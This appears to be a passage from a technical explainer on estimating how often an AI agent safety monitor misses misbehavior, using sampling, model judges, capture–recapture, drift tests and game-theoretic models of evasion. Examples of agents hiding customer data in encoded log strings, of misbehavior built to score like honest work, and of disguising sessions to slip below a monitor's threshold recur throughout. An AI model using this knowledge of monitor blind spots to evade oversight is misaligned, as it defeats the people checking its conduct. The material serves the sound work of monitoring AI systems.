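Importance sampling gives each session its own probability of selection, based on its score, instead of grouping sessions into strata. It corrects for the unequal probabilities with the same inverse-probability weights that Stripe uses. Marchant and Rubinstein developed an adaptive version that updates the probabilities as labels come in.

They tested their method on seven data sets, one of which contained 85,443 card payments, with 580 genuine payments for every fraud. After 2,000 labels, the method estimated the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, at least as accurately as the alternatives on all but one data set. But when the classifier's own probabilities were accurate, adaptive sampling improved little on ordinary importance sampling.

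Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two approaches by sampling cases within each stratum according to their scores. They point out that Neyman allocation is hard to use on a deployed model because it requires each stratum's error rate, which is what the labels are collected to estimate. They instead divided reviews among the strata in proportion to size.

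The rarest errors were in a private data set of 342,035 cases, where the classifier got 0.44% wrong. With 500 labels, the combined method was as accurate as random sampling with about 3,200. With 2,500 labels, the gain was smaller, about 4.5-fold, and importance sampling alone did slightly better than the combined method. When the scores are poor, importance sampling alone can be less accurate than random sampling, as it was on a small breast cancer data set.

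An error rate of 0.44% is about 110 times the share of misses among unflagged sessions in the running example. If a developer achieved the same sixfold gain in that example, 3,000 reviews would be as informative as about 19,000 random ones, but a useful count needs 276,000 random reviews.

The gain also depends on how well the scores predict the misses. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing in some random draws if the labels will be reused for other measures. But a rare miss found among low-scoring items still carries a very large weight, as some payments did at Stripe. In the Neyman plan above, a single bad session found outside the top 1% would add 385 to the estimated number of misses.

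### Adding a cheap model judge

A language model can read every unflagged session, which no team of people could do. Its verdicts will contain errors, but people can measure those errors on a random subset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. With verdicts of 1 for bad and 0 for harmless:

estimated share of bad sessions = judge's average over all sessions + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) over the subset

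The 95% interval around the estimate is:

± 1.96 · √( variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N )

Here n is the number of sessions that people read, and N is the much larger number that only the judge reads. The estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. Whether it is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone depends mainly on the first variance. For yes-or-no verdicts on rare events, that variance is roughly the share of sessions the judge gets wrong, and the variance of the human labels is roughly the share of sessions that are bad. The judge therefore narrows the interval only if it makes fewer errors than there are bad sessions.

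That condition is hard to meet when only 40 of 994,841 sessions are bad. Suppose the judge catches 30 of the 40 and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions. About 995 of its 1,025 flags are then false, and adding the 10 bad sessions it misses brings its errors to about 1,005. With 3,000 human reviews, the standard error of the estimated number of misses rises from 115 to about 577.

For example, the random subset would usually contain no misses and about three of the judge's false flags. With three false flags, the estimate is 1,025 − 995 = 30. With two it would be 362, and with four it would be −301.

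The method works much better where bad sessions are more common. In the top 1% of unflagged scores, the same judge would make about 17 errors, compared with 30 bad sessions. With 3,000 human reviews there, the standard error would fall from about 8 to about 6.

A later version called PPI++ is meant to protect against poor judges. It multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, estimated from how closely the judge's verdicts agree with the human ones. If the two sets of verdicts seem unrelated, λ is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. With unlimited human labels, PPI++ can never do worse than ignoring the judge. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can do worse with a limited number, because λ has to be estimated. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1/√(n − 2),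 where n is the number of human labels.

The judge in the example would easily pass that test, since its correlation with the truth is about 0.15 and the minimum for 3,000 labels is 0.018. But the variance can fall by at most the square of the correlation, here about 2%, so the standard error would fall from 115 to about 114.

Rare events also make the estimate of λ unreliable. In 89% of samples the reviewers find no miss, so the human labels are all zero and λ is estimated as zero. The estimated number of misses is then zero, and the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, although the rule of three gives an upper limit of 995 misses. Mani and colleagues found intervals that were too narrow even in a much easier case, with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81. Intervals from the simplest form of PPI++ contained the true value only 87% of the time.

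A weak judge can be of little use even when the event is common. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a model's preferences between pairs of answers correlated only weakly with people's, and PPI++ improved only marginally on using the human labels alone.

Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates explicitly. If the judge has recall r and false positive rate f, the share of bad sessions follows from the share it flags:

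share bad = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the judge flags 0.103% of sessions and has a false positive rate of 0.100% and a recall of 75%. With these values, the formula gives the correct number of misses, 40. If the developer believed the false positive rate was 0.090%, the formula would give about 173 misses, and at 0.110% it would give a negative number.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide cases into strata. A version that divides cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

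But the judge's recall can be estimated only from confirmed bad cases. When the human sample contains none, Shen and colleagues' method allows any recall from 12.5% to 87.5%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends prediction-powered estimates to a classifier's recall and AUC, but these estimates also depend on confirmed bad cases.

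The judge is far more useful for choosing what people read. If reviewers read all 1,025 sessions it flagged, they would find 30 of the 40 misses, using about a third of the month's 3,000 reviews. They could spend the other 1,975 on a random sample of sessions that neither the monitor nor the judge flagged. Even if they found no misses in that sample, there could still be up to about 1,500 among the unflagged sessions, so the developer could not show that it had found most of the bad sessions, even though it had.

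### Estimating what two sources both missed

Capture–recapture tries to count the unseen cases from those that two separate searches found. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries a mark. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. With n₁ cases from one source, n₂ from another and m found by both:

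estimated total = n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose users report 10 of the monitor's 40 misses and a search of old transcripts finds 12, with 3 in common. The estimated total is 10 × 12 / 3 = 40, which is correct. The two sources found 19 different cases, so 21 are still unknown. With such small numbers, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 2 would give 60, and with no overlap there is no estimate because the formula divides by zero.

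Even with plenty of cases, the formula is right only if the sources are independent, meaning that being found by one doesn't change a case's chance of being found by the other. The sources usually aren't independent, because some misbehavior is easier to notice. Suppose that 20 of the 40 misses are conspicuous and 20 are well hidden. Users report half of the conspicuous ones, the search finds 60% of them, and neither finds any of the hidden ones. The sources still find 10 and 12 cases, but the overlap is now about 6, so the formula gives an estimate of about 20, which is the number of conspicuous misses alone.

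Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers shows the size of this error on real decisions. The testers stopped 143 dangerous commands and the monitor blocked 937, including 137 that the testers also stopped. The formula gives a total of 978 dangerous commands, which implies that about 35 got past both, but 110 actually did.

The estimate will instead be too high if users mostly notice deleted files and the transcript search mostly targets leaked data, because few cases will appear in both. With three or more sources, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still have to assume something about the cases that no source found.

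A random audit solves the problem of dependence, because chance decides which sessions it covers. But the audit again needs a very large sample to find enough bad sessions to produce an overlap. For a developer with only user reports and transcript searches, the formula probably works best as a rough lower limit, if the sources tend to notice the same obvious cases.

### Dividing the budget between alerts and audits

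Reviewers who want to catch misbehavior should read alerts first:

| Where reviewers read | Sessions | Bad | Reviews per bad session found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,159 | 160 | 32 |
| Top 1% of unflagged scores | 9,948 | 30 | 332 |
| All other sessions | 984,893 | 10 | 98,489 |

The best way to divide reviews is different when the goal is measurement. Reading 1,000 randomly chosen alerts would estimate the number of real ones (160) with a standard error of about 26, far smaller than the uncertainty about misses. To estimate the total number of bad sessions as precisely as possible, Neyman allocation would put only about a fifth of all reviews into alerts.

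In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested whether it helps to divert a few fraud checks from the riskiest payments. They used 12 million Worldline payments from 60 days and allowed 100 checks a day. They compared checking the 100 riskiest payments with several forms of active learning, in which the classifier also requests labels that might help it improve. In these, 5 of the 100 daily checks went to random payments, unusual ones or ones the classifier was unsure about.

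None of these exploration methods on its own beat checking the riskiest payments, and random checks made the alerts significantly less precise. This isn't surprising, because five random checks a day come to 300 over the period, and at a fraud rate of about 0.2%, 300 payments would include fewer than one fraud on average.

Adding 1,000 random payments to the training data each day and labeling them all genuine, without checking them, raised alert precision by 5.8%. Fraud is so rare that almost all of those labels were correct, and the payments gave the classifier examples of ordinary activity. For an AI monitor, a monthly sample of 1,000 random unflagged sessions would contain a miss in only about one month out of 25. Labeling them all harmless should therefore do little damage, but it can't reveal any misses.

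The study measured how well each strategy detected fraud, so it doesn't show that random checks are useless for estimating misses. Carcillo and colleagues also cite research on changing data in which random sampling was better at detecting changes far from the classifier's decision boundary. The new kind of misbehavior that scores like honest work is such a change.

Developers could also save time reviewing alerts. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify false alarms without any labeled alerts. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier on confirmed examples of one class and an unlabeled pool containing both classes. They used 40 safe sessions that had raised no alert as the confirmed examples and the monitor's alerts as the pool.

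The 40 known safe sessions introduce selection bias because the monitor had accepted all of them, whereas the researchers wanted to find safe sessions it had rejected. Their method therefore shifts the safe examples toward the boundary between alerts and non-alerts, and does not treat every alert as unsafe during training.

They tested it on 510 alerts from three monitors, of which 239 were false alarms. Of the 27 alerts it ranked most likely to be false alarms, an average of 22.7 were false alarms. The best competing method of the same type found 17, a language model judging each alert separately found 18, and ranking by the monitors' own scores found 12, about as many as picking at random. In a larger test with 4,054 alerts, it found 94 false alarms in the top 5% of its ranking, compared with 66 for the competing method.

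These results cover only false alarms, not misses. Reviewers could use them to free up time for audits by giving the likely false alarms only a quick look, but about 4 of the top 27 were real. A developer who dismissed such alerts unread would therefore miss some misbehavior that the monitor had caught.

The number of alerts reviewers can safely skip depends on whether the monitor only reports an action or also blocks it. If it only reports, skipping an alert may mean that nobody acts on a bad session. If it blocks the action, it has already prevented the harm, and reviewers only need to read a random sample of alerts to measure how often the blocks are right. The developer in the example could then read 1,000 of its 5,159 monthly alerts and free up 4,159 reviews, but users would have to appeal mistaken blocks themselves.

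The value of a review also depends on what people can do with the result. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranked AI-generated answers for checking by how likely an error was, how easily it could be fixed and how much it mattered. On a constructed test set where half the answers were wrong, this ranking caught about as many errors as ranking by risk alone, but left 72% of the wrong answers uncorrected instead of 88%.

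By the same reasoning, a miss found far below the threshold may be as useful as many ordinary alerts, because it can reveal a method the monitor doesn't recognize and provide the first training example of it. In the month when half of the bad sessions used a new method, 3,000 random reviews outside the top 1% would have had about a 27% chance of finding at least one miss, and 10,000 would have had about a 65% chance.

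## Can a monitor's decay be noticed before the labels arrive?

A developer can compare this month's sessions and scores with last month's without waiting for labels. This can show that agents have started doing a different kind of work, or that the monitor's scores have risen or fallen. It can't show that behavior which looks the same as before has become harmful, and when misbehavior is rare, it usually can't show that the monitor is missing more of it.

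### The limit for tests without labels

Suppose a test takes a month of unlabeled sessions and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Consider two worlds:

- In one, nothing has changed. Agents write long encoded strings to log files, as they did last month, and the strings are ordinary debugging output.
- In the other, agents write strings that look just the same to the test, but some of them now contain customers' data.

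The test receives inputs with the same probability distribution in both worlds, so its chance of raising an alarm is also the same:

P(alarm | some strings contain data) = P(alarm | nothing has changed) ≤ α

Here α is the false alarm rate the developer accepts. If α is 5%, the test detects the change at most 5% of the time, and a developer who raised an alarm at random one month in 20 would do just as well. A larger sample or a cleverer statistic wouldn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the test works. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the general result that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from them. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that without labels, one can detect drift in the inputs, whether or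 not their meaning also changes, but never a change in meaning alone.

The limit depends on what information the test uses. Software that decoded the strings could tell the two worlds apart, but a test that uses only a summary of each case, such as a score, can miss changes that are obvious in the full data. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs such changes for conformal test martingales, a family of tests that check how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones. In its example, the test looks at how well one quantity predicts another. If the averages of both quantities shift together along the prediction line, the fit stays the same and the test doesn't detect the shift, however large it is.

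According to *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), every scoring rule for such tests leaves some changes undetectable. In one demonstration, visibly altering images of handwritten digits had no effect on the test. Someone who knew the scoring rule could exploit this blind spot, but it exists even when nobody is trying to evade the test.

### Comparing score distributions

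The simplest check compares the monitor's current scores with those from a reference month. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), for which they divide the scores into bands and calculate:

PSI = sum over bands of (q − p) · ln(q / p)

Here p is the share of cases in a band during the reference month and q is the share now. The index is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions move apart. An invented example:

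| Score | Reference month | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 90% | 80% | 0.012 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 8% | 15% | 0.044 |
| Above 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.027 |

The PSI totals 0.083. Financial firms commonly treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, but Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that this rule of thumb has no known error rate. By that rule, this month shows no significant shift, even though the share of sessions scoring above 1% has risen two and a half times.

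The check works only if a monitor's decline noticeably changes the spread of its scores, and rare misbehavior hardly affects that spread. In the running example, if half of the 200 bad sessions use a new method that scores like honest work, misses triple from 40 to 120, but alerts fall only from 5,159 to about 5,080 out of a million sessions. The PSI, calculated with two bands, above and below the threshold, is about 0.000001.

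Significance tests can detect much smaller changes, but mostly ones that don't indicate decay. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of cases below each score in two months and measures the largest gap. With a million sessions in each month, a gap of 0.19 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. A slight change in what users ask agents to do could easily cause a gap that large, while the new method of misbehavior changes the share of alerts by only 0.008 percentage points. Solozobov cites a study of supply chain models in which every test of this kind was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

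One way to reduce irrelevant alarms is to look only at cases near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the classifier's decision. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes tracking where unlabeled cases fall relative to the boundary. Tracking this could help if a new kind of misbehavior scored just below the threshold, but not if it scored as low as honest work.

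Solozobov illustrated the difference between the types of drift with a simulation on 590,540 online card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days, then combined checks on its scores, inputs and confidence to monitor it over the next five 30-day periods. When he added random noise to three of the 52 inputs, the combined result changed noticeably in all five periods. When he left the inputs alone and relabeled more and more frauds as genuine, it did not change noticeably in any of them, although the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

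The second result was guaranteed because the checks never used the labels. The first also depends on the study's design. Solozobov counted drift as detected when an altered period differed from an unaltered copy of the same period, which an operator never has.

In the other study, Solozobov applied similar checks to 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018, using a classifier trained on the 2008 loans. The inputs exceeded the alarm level in every later year. From 2012 on, all four checks raised alarms each year even before he added any drift, so adding drift couldn't raise the overall alarm any further. The size of the shift also didn't follow the default rate. The PSI of the scores peaked in 2013, when 16% of borrowers defaulted, and was lower in 2017, when 27% did.

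Most developers would replace a reference period long before it was ten years old. But if they replace it every month, a slow decline may never raise an alarm, because the change from one month to the next may always be too small.

### Estimating errors from the monitor's own scores

If a monitor is calibrated, its scores can stand in for the missing labels. The scores below the threshold, as noted earlier, add up to the expected number of misses. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out similar sums for alerts, as part of a method called confidence-based performance estimation:

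true alerts ≈ sum of scores above the threshold

false alerts ≈ sum of (1 − score) above the threshold

These totals, together with the misses, give estimates of precision and recall. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (2025) reports that if the scores are calibrated, the estimates are right on average and become more accurate with more data. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance* proves a similar result for accuracy.

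But a developer worried about drift wants to check calibration itself. Suppose the monitor raises 100 alerts, each with a score of 30%. The method estimates that 30 of them are true, a precision of 30%. If only 15 are true, the estimate is still 30, and the developer can't detect the error from the scores.

It fails in much the same way when bad sessions become rarer. Suppose every alert in the running example scores 3.1%, which is correct in a normal month. The method then gives these results:

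| | Estimated true alerts | Actual | Estimated misses | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 160 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad sessions halve | 158 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Half use a new method | 158 | about 81 | 40 | about 120 |

The estimates barely move because harmless sessions, whose scores haven't changed, make up nearly all of the traffic at every score.

The method can handle some changes in the mix of cases. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, describes a version called PAPE. It gives more weight to the older labeled cases that resemble current traffic and recalibrates the scores before estimating performance. In the earlier example, where riskier web sessions grew from half to 90% of the sessions scoring 3%, PAPE could correct the score to about 4.6%.

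PAPE gave the best estimates of all the methods tested on more than 900 combinations of census data sets and models. But Kivimäki warns that it may fail if the correct labels for the same inputs change, or if new cases fall outside the range of the old ones. For example, a developer whose agents had never browsed the web would have no labeled web sessions to give more weight to.

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes simpler related methods. One estimates the model's current accuracy by subtracting any drop in its average confidence from its earlier accuracy. Another learns a confidence cutoff from labeled data and estimates accuracy as the share of new cases above that cutoff. But accuracy is of little use for rare misbehavior, since a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.98% of the sessions in the running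 example correctly.

### Comparing different monitors

If two monitors disagree about whether a session is bad, one of them must be wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the share of sessions on which they disagree. The developer can measure this disagreement without labels, and a rise in it can show that at least one monitor has become less reliable.

Solozobov expects fewer false alarms from this method than from checks on inputs, because models often still agree after a harmless change. But the method requires running more than one model, and it fails when a change affects all of them in the same way. Two monitors built on the same language model, or trained on the same confirmed cases, probably share many weaknesses.

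Rarity also makes it hard to notice decay from disagreements between monitors. Suppose the developer in the running example adds a second monitor with the same error rates as the first but unrelated mistakes. The two will disagree about roughly 9,950 harmless sessions a month. Before the switch to the new method, they will also disagree about roughly 32 of the 100 bad sessions that will switch. If the second monitor still catches 80 of those afterward and the first catches almost none, they will disagree about roughly 80. The total therefore rises by about 48, but chance alone typically moves it by about 100, so the disagreement rate would look normal.

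The individual disagreements are much more informative. The second monitor would flag about 5,000 sessions that the first did not, and about one in 60 of those would involve the new method, compared with one in 10,000 among all the sessions the first monitor left unflagged. Reviewers could sample these disagreements every month without waiting for the rate to rise.

A developer can also compare two versions of the same monitor. Anthropic's transcript monitor flagged far more of the actions in the company's most serious cybersecurity incident when it didn't read the model's reasoning. Running it both ways would have revealed that gap before anyone labeled the incident.

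### A model that predicts the classifier's mistakes

*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* introduced Mastercard's PRODEM in 2025. PRODEM uses a second model to predict when a fraud classifier will be wrong. It is meant for settings where labels arrive one to six months late.

The fraud classifier consists of decision trees, which can score payments quickly. The second model is a more complex neural network that receives the same inputs. It learns to imitate the classifier's scores and to estimate the probability that each decision is wrong. PRODEM counts a predicted error as a false alarm if the classifier flagged the payment and as a missed fraud if the classifier let it through. By default, PRODEM warns the operator when the estimated share of fraud value caught falls below 75% of its starting level or when estimated false alarms rise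 above 125% of theirs.

The researchers tested PRODEM on two private data sets, each covering nine months. One had over 3 million card payments a month and the other about 5 million card accounts. They trained the fraud classifier on the first two months and the second model on the third, then tested both on the remaining six. About two-thirds of the errors that PRODEM predicted were real, and it found about two-thirds of all errors. Methods that treat low confidence as a sign of error reached about half at best.

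PRODEM raised its first warning in the fourth test month on both data sets. The alternatives, which included the confidence methods and two comparisons of distributions, took until the fifth or sixth. PRODEM tracked false alarms more closely than fraud caught:

| Change from first to sixth test month | Payments: actual | Payments: estimated | Accounts: actual | Accounts: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
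| Share of fraud value caught | −56% | −34% | −32% | −51% |
| False alarms | +201% | +170% | +173% | +144% |

These results are promising, but they don't establish that PRODEM is the better warning system. The researchers report no false alarm rate, and a system that raised a warning every month would have warned sooner than PRODEM. Also, their formula for the share of fraud value caught divides by the total value of actual fraud, which nobody knows before the labels arrive.

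PRODEM also needs labels from the third month to train its second model. If those labels took six months to arrive, the second model wouldn't be ready until the end of the test, well after PRODEM raised its first warning. With a delay of one to three months, it would have been ready in time.

The approach assumes that the classifier will keep making the kinds of mistakes it made when the second model was trained. For an AI monitor, those mistakes would be almost entirely false alerts. In the running example, the monitor makes 5,039 errors a month, of which 40 are misses, and the developer knows about few of those. The second model could therefore learn a lot about which honest sessions trigger false alerts, but very little about which bad sessions the monitor misses.

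### Why repeated checks need a different test

An ordinary significance test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was chosen in advance. An operator who runs such a test on each month's new data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes, since 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. With weekly tests the chance is 93%, and with daily tests a false alarm is practically certain. Repeatedly testing a growing dataset also raises the chance of a false alarm, but more slowly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that uncorrected repeated tests far exceeded their intended 5% false alarm rate.

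Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, explains them as a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. An operator might start with $1 and bet on whether each new score will be above or below the median of all earlier ones. If it is above, the money grows by half, and if it is below, the money shrinks by half. When nothing has changed, both outcomes are equally likely, so the operator can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then gives:

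P(the money ever reaches $1/α) ≤ α

If the operator raises an alarm only when the $1 has grown to $20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If scores drift upward so that 70% fall above the old median, the money typically reaches $20 after about 40 sessions.

The guarantee holds only if the sessions would otherwise be interchangeable. Card payment patterns vary with the calendar, so an operator might win a lot of money every Saturday even if there had been no lasting change. Comparing Saturdays only with other Saturdays would help.

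Farran bets on how actual outcomes compare with the predicted probabilities, so his own test needs labels. The test detected simulated changes about as often as the best standard methods, but it was much slower when the change affected only some kinds of cases, as a new method of misbehavior usually would.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, combined anytime-valid testing with a second model that predicts errors. Their test has three steps:

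1. Train the second model on labeled cases to estimate how large the first model's error is on each one.
2. Use other labeled cases to find a cutoff above which at most about 20% of cases really have low error.
3. After deployment, track the share of cases above the cutoff, subtract the share known to be there by mistake and a margin for chance, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds its original level.

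The margin stays valid each time the results are checked, but the false alarm guarantee also requires that low-error cases don't start landing above the cutoff more often than before. Unfamiliar but harmless work could break that condition. The test can't detect new errors that the second model places below the cutoff.

In tests with artificial changes to four data sets, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second model estimated the size of each error poorly, but it could still separate most large errors from small ones. In tests with natural differences between US states and years in census data, the method detected 48% of harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

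Even if the developer in the running example knew every error, a test of the total error rate wouldn't reveal the new method. The 80 additional misses would raise the monthly number of errors from 5,039 to about 5,119, but that number typically varies by about 70 by chance alone. The developer would have to track misses separately or give them much more weight than false alerts.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a small, steady supply of true labels. At each step of its main tests, people label one case and a model labels 15 others. The method uses the human labels to correct the model's labels, as in prediction-powered inference, and calculates a lower limit on the error rate that stays valid however often it is checked. Its false alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the model's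 labels are.

In one test, a small language model answered questions that became much harder from step 200 on. Its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 with human labels alone. When GPT-4.1 supplied the additional labels, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. In a test with images, the method took about 160 steps to detect the problem instead of 200, and a method without any human labels did not detect it in the time allowed. The researchers accepted a 25% total chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delays.

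Banks can't easily get such labels on the day of a payment, but reviewers can often judge an agent's log as soon as the session ends. The method therefore suits monitors of AI agents better than it suits fraud detection. It is still little use for rare misses, because a session chosen at random at each step would be a bad one only about once in 5,000 steps.

Both of these tests also track the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can delay an alarm. Suppose a monitor works well for a year and its error rate then rises by twice the increase the developer will tolerate. The average will take another year to pass the permitted level. The developer can avoid this by restarting the test each month, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

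### What an operator can learn from an alarm

An alarm from a test that uses only inputs or scores shows that the traffic has changed. The cause could be new customers, a software fault or misbehavior. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the monitor still works, since the changes in misbehavior described here would rarely trigger one.

Alarms are more useful when they cover a narrow activity. Suppose agents normally write encoded strings to log files in 2,000 sessions a month, and 100 more sessions now do so to send out data. Chance typically moves this count by about 45 from month to month. A check with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm at 74 sessions above normal, so it would probably detect the rise. Reviewers would then know to look at these 2,100 sessions. About 5% of them are bad, so if reviewers read 60 at random, they would find at least one bad session about 95% of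 the time.

But the developer doesn't know in advance which activity to watch, so it would have to check many. Fifty such checks would produce about 30 false alarms a year. If one harmful change a year also raised an alarm, about one alarm in 31 would be real. Reducing each check's false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave less than one false alarm a year. But each check would then need a rise of about 138 sessions to raise an alarm, and would miss the 100-session rise about four times out of five.

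False alarms also make people less attentive. Anthropic's paid testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands after answering dozens of permission prompts. Drift alarms are less frequent, but engineers who have investigated 20 of them and found nothing will probably check the next one less carefully. Solozobov warns that alerts cause this kind of fatigue when they indicate only a possible change and give no guidance on what to do.

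Responding to every alarm in the same way, whether or not reviewers believe it, would limit the damage from false alarms. If each alarm leads reviewers to read 60 sessions of the activity that changed, false alarms take up about 150 reviews a month, or 5% of the 3,000 that the team in the running example can do.

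## How do adversaries adapt to a detector, and could AI agents do the same?

A detector can cause drift, because people change their methods once it starts catching them. Other drift, such as the change in card payments at weekends, would happen without the detector. The behavior of AI agents can also shift toward what a monitor misses, even if no agent tries to evade it, because developers may use monitors when they train agents and choose between versions.

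### Paying for a disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer can change the words in an email, but each change has a cost. He looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get the email past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than he stands to gain. Some emails aren't worth disguising, because the changes needed would stop them from selling anything.

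The researchers simulated the game with 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When the simulated spammer could add about 20 words to each email, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that also considers the probability that the spammer started from a different email and that this one was the easiest way to disguise it. Against the same spammer, the new filter missed only 93 spam emails and flagged no legitimate ones. Against a spammer who swapped words for synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

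These are close to best-case results, because the researchers gave the new filter the spammer's exact costs and strategy, which a real defender would have to guess. Dalvi and colleagues also argue that methods for ordinary drift don't solve the problem, because those methods allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar game with a fixed order of moves. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, then decides whether changing the classifier's inputs is worth the effort or money. Jury therefore has to pick a classifier that will still be accurate after Contestant responds. In one of the paper's examples, a school uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do, and parents respond by filling the attic with unread books.

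The running example can show what such a response does to recall. Suppose that people deliberately misuse agents in all 200 bad sessions, and that the monitor rates sessions on a 10-point scale with a threshold of 6. Of the 160 bad sessions it flags, 30 score between 6 and 7, 40 between 7 and 8, and 90 above 8. Lowering a session's score by one point costs the user $10 of effort, and getting past the monitor is worth $20. Users will then disguise every session that scores less than 2 points above the threshold:

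| | Threshold | Bad sessions flagged | Recall | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 6 | 160 | 80% | 4,999 | 3.1% |
| Users adapt | 6 | 90 | 45% | 4,999 | 1.8% |
| Users adapt, but disguise costs twice as much | 6 | 130 | 65% | 4,999 | 2.5% |
| Developer lowers the threshold and users adapt again | 4 | 160 | 80% | 20,000 | 0.8% |

In the last row, a session that originally scored 6 or more would have to lower its score by over 2 points to get through, which isn't worth it. The monitor therefore catches the original 160 again. But it also flags about 15,000 more harmless sessions, if that many score between 4 and 6. In Hardt and colleagues' model, honest people also respond to the classifier. They would change their sessions to stay below 4, so there would be no extra false alerts, but they would bear the burden of making those changes.

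Making disguise harder avoids this problem. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer can't remove a link to malicious software without defeating the purpose of the message. Similarly, a monitor is harder to fool if it relies on evidence that people can't remove without giving up what they want.

Keeping the monitor secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues note that details can leak and that outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek studied attackers who start without full knowledge of a classifier and learn what they need.

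### Retraining on data the monitor has changed

When a developer retrains a monitor, people respond to the new version, and their response shapes the next training set. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked whether this cycle ever settles. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each retraining then gives:

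θ_next = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_now)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again.

Suppose the correct weight for one of a monitor's warning signs is 10 when nobody avoids the sign. As the monitor gives the sign more weight, more people avoid it and it becomes less informative. If each point of weight lowers the correct weight by half a point, successive retrainings give weights of 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching 6.67. If each point lowers it by a full point, the weight alternates between 10 and 0 indefinitely.

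Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can shift per unit change in the model, β is how strongly such a shift can affect training, and γ is how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best parameters. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which corresponds to the half point in the example. If the condition fails, retraining may never reach a stable model.

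When Dalvi and colleagues repeated their spam game, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. The spammer added words typical of legitimate email, and the retrained filter treated those words as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, so the next filter treated them as harmless again.

Smaller updates can stop such cycles. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes retraining with a penalty on large changes between versions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, instead retrained on data from several earlier rounds and proved that this settles in a broader class of problems. In the example that alternates between 10 and 0, averaging the last two weights gives 5, and retraining then leaves the weight at 5.

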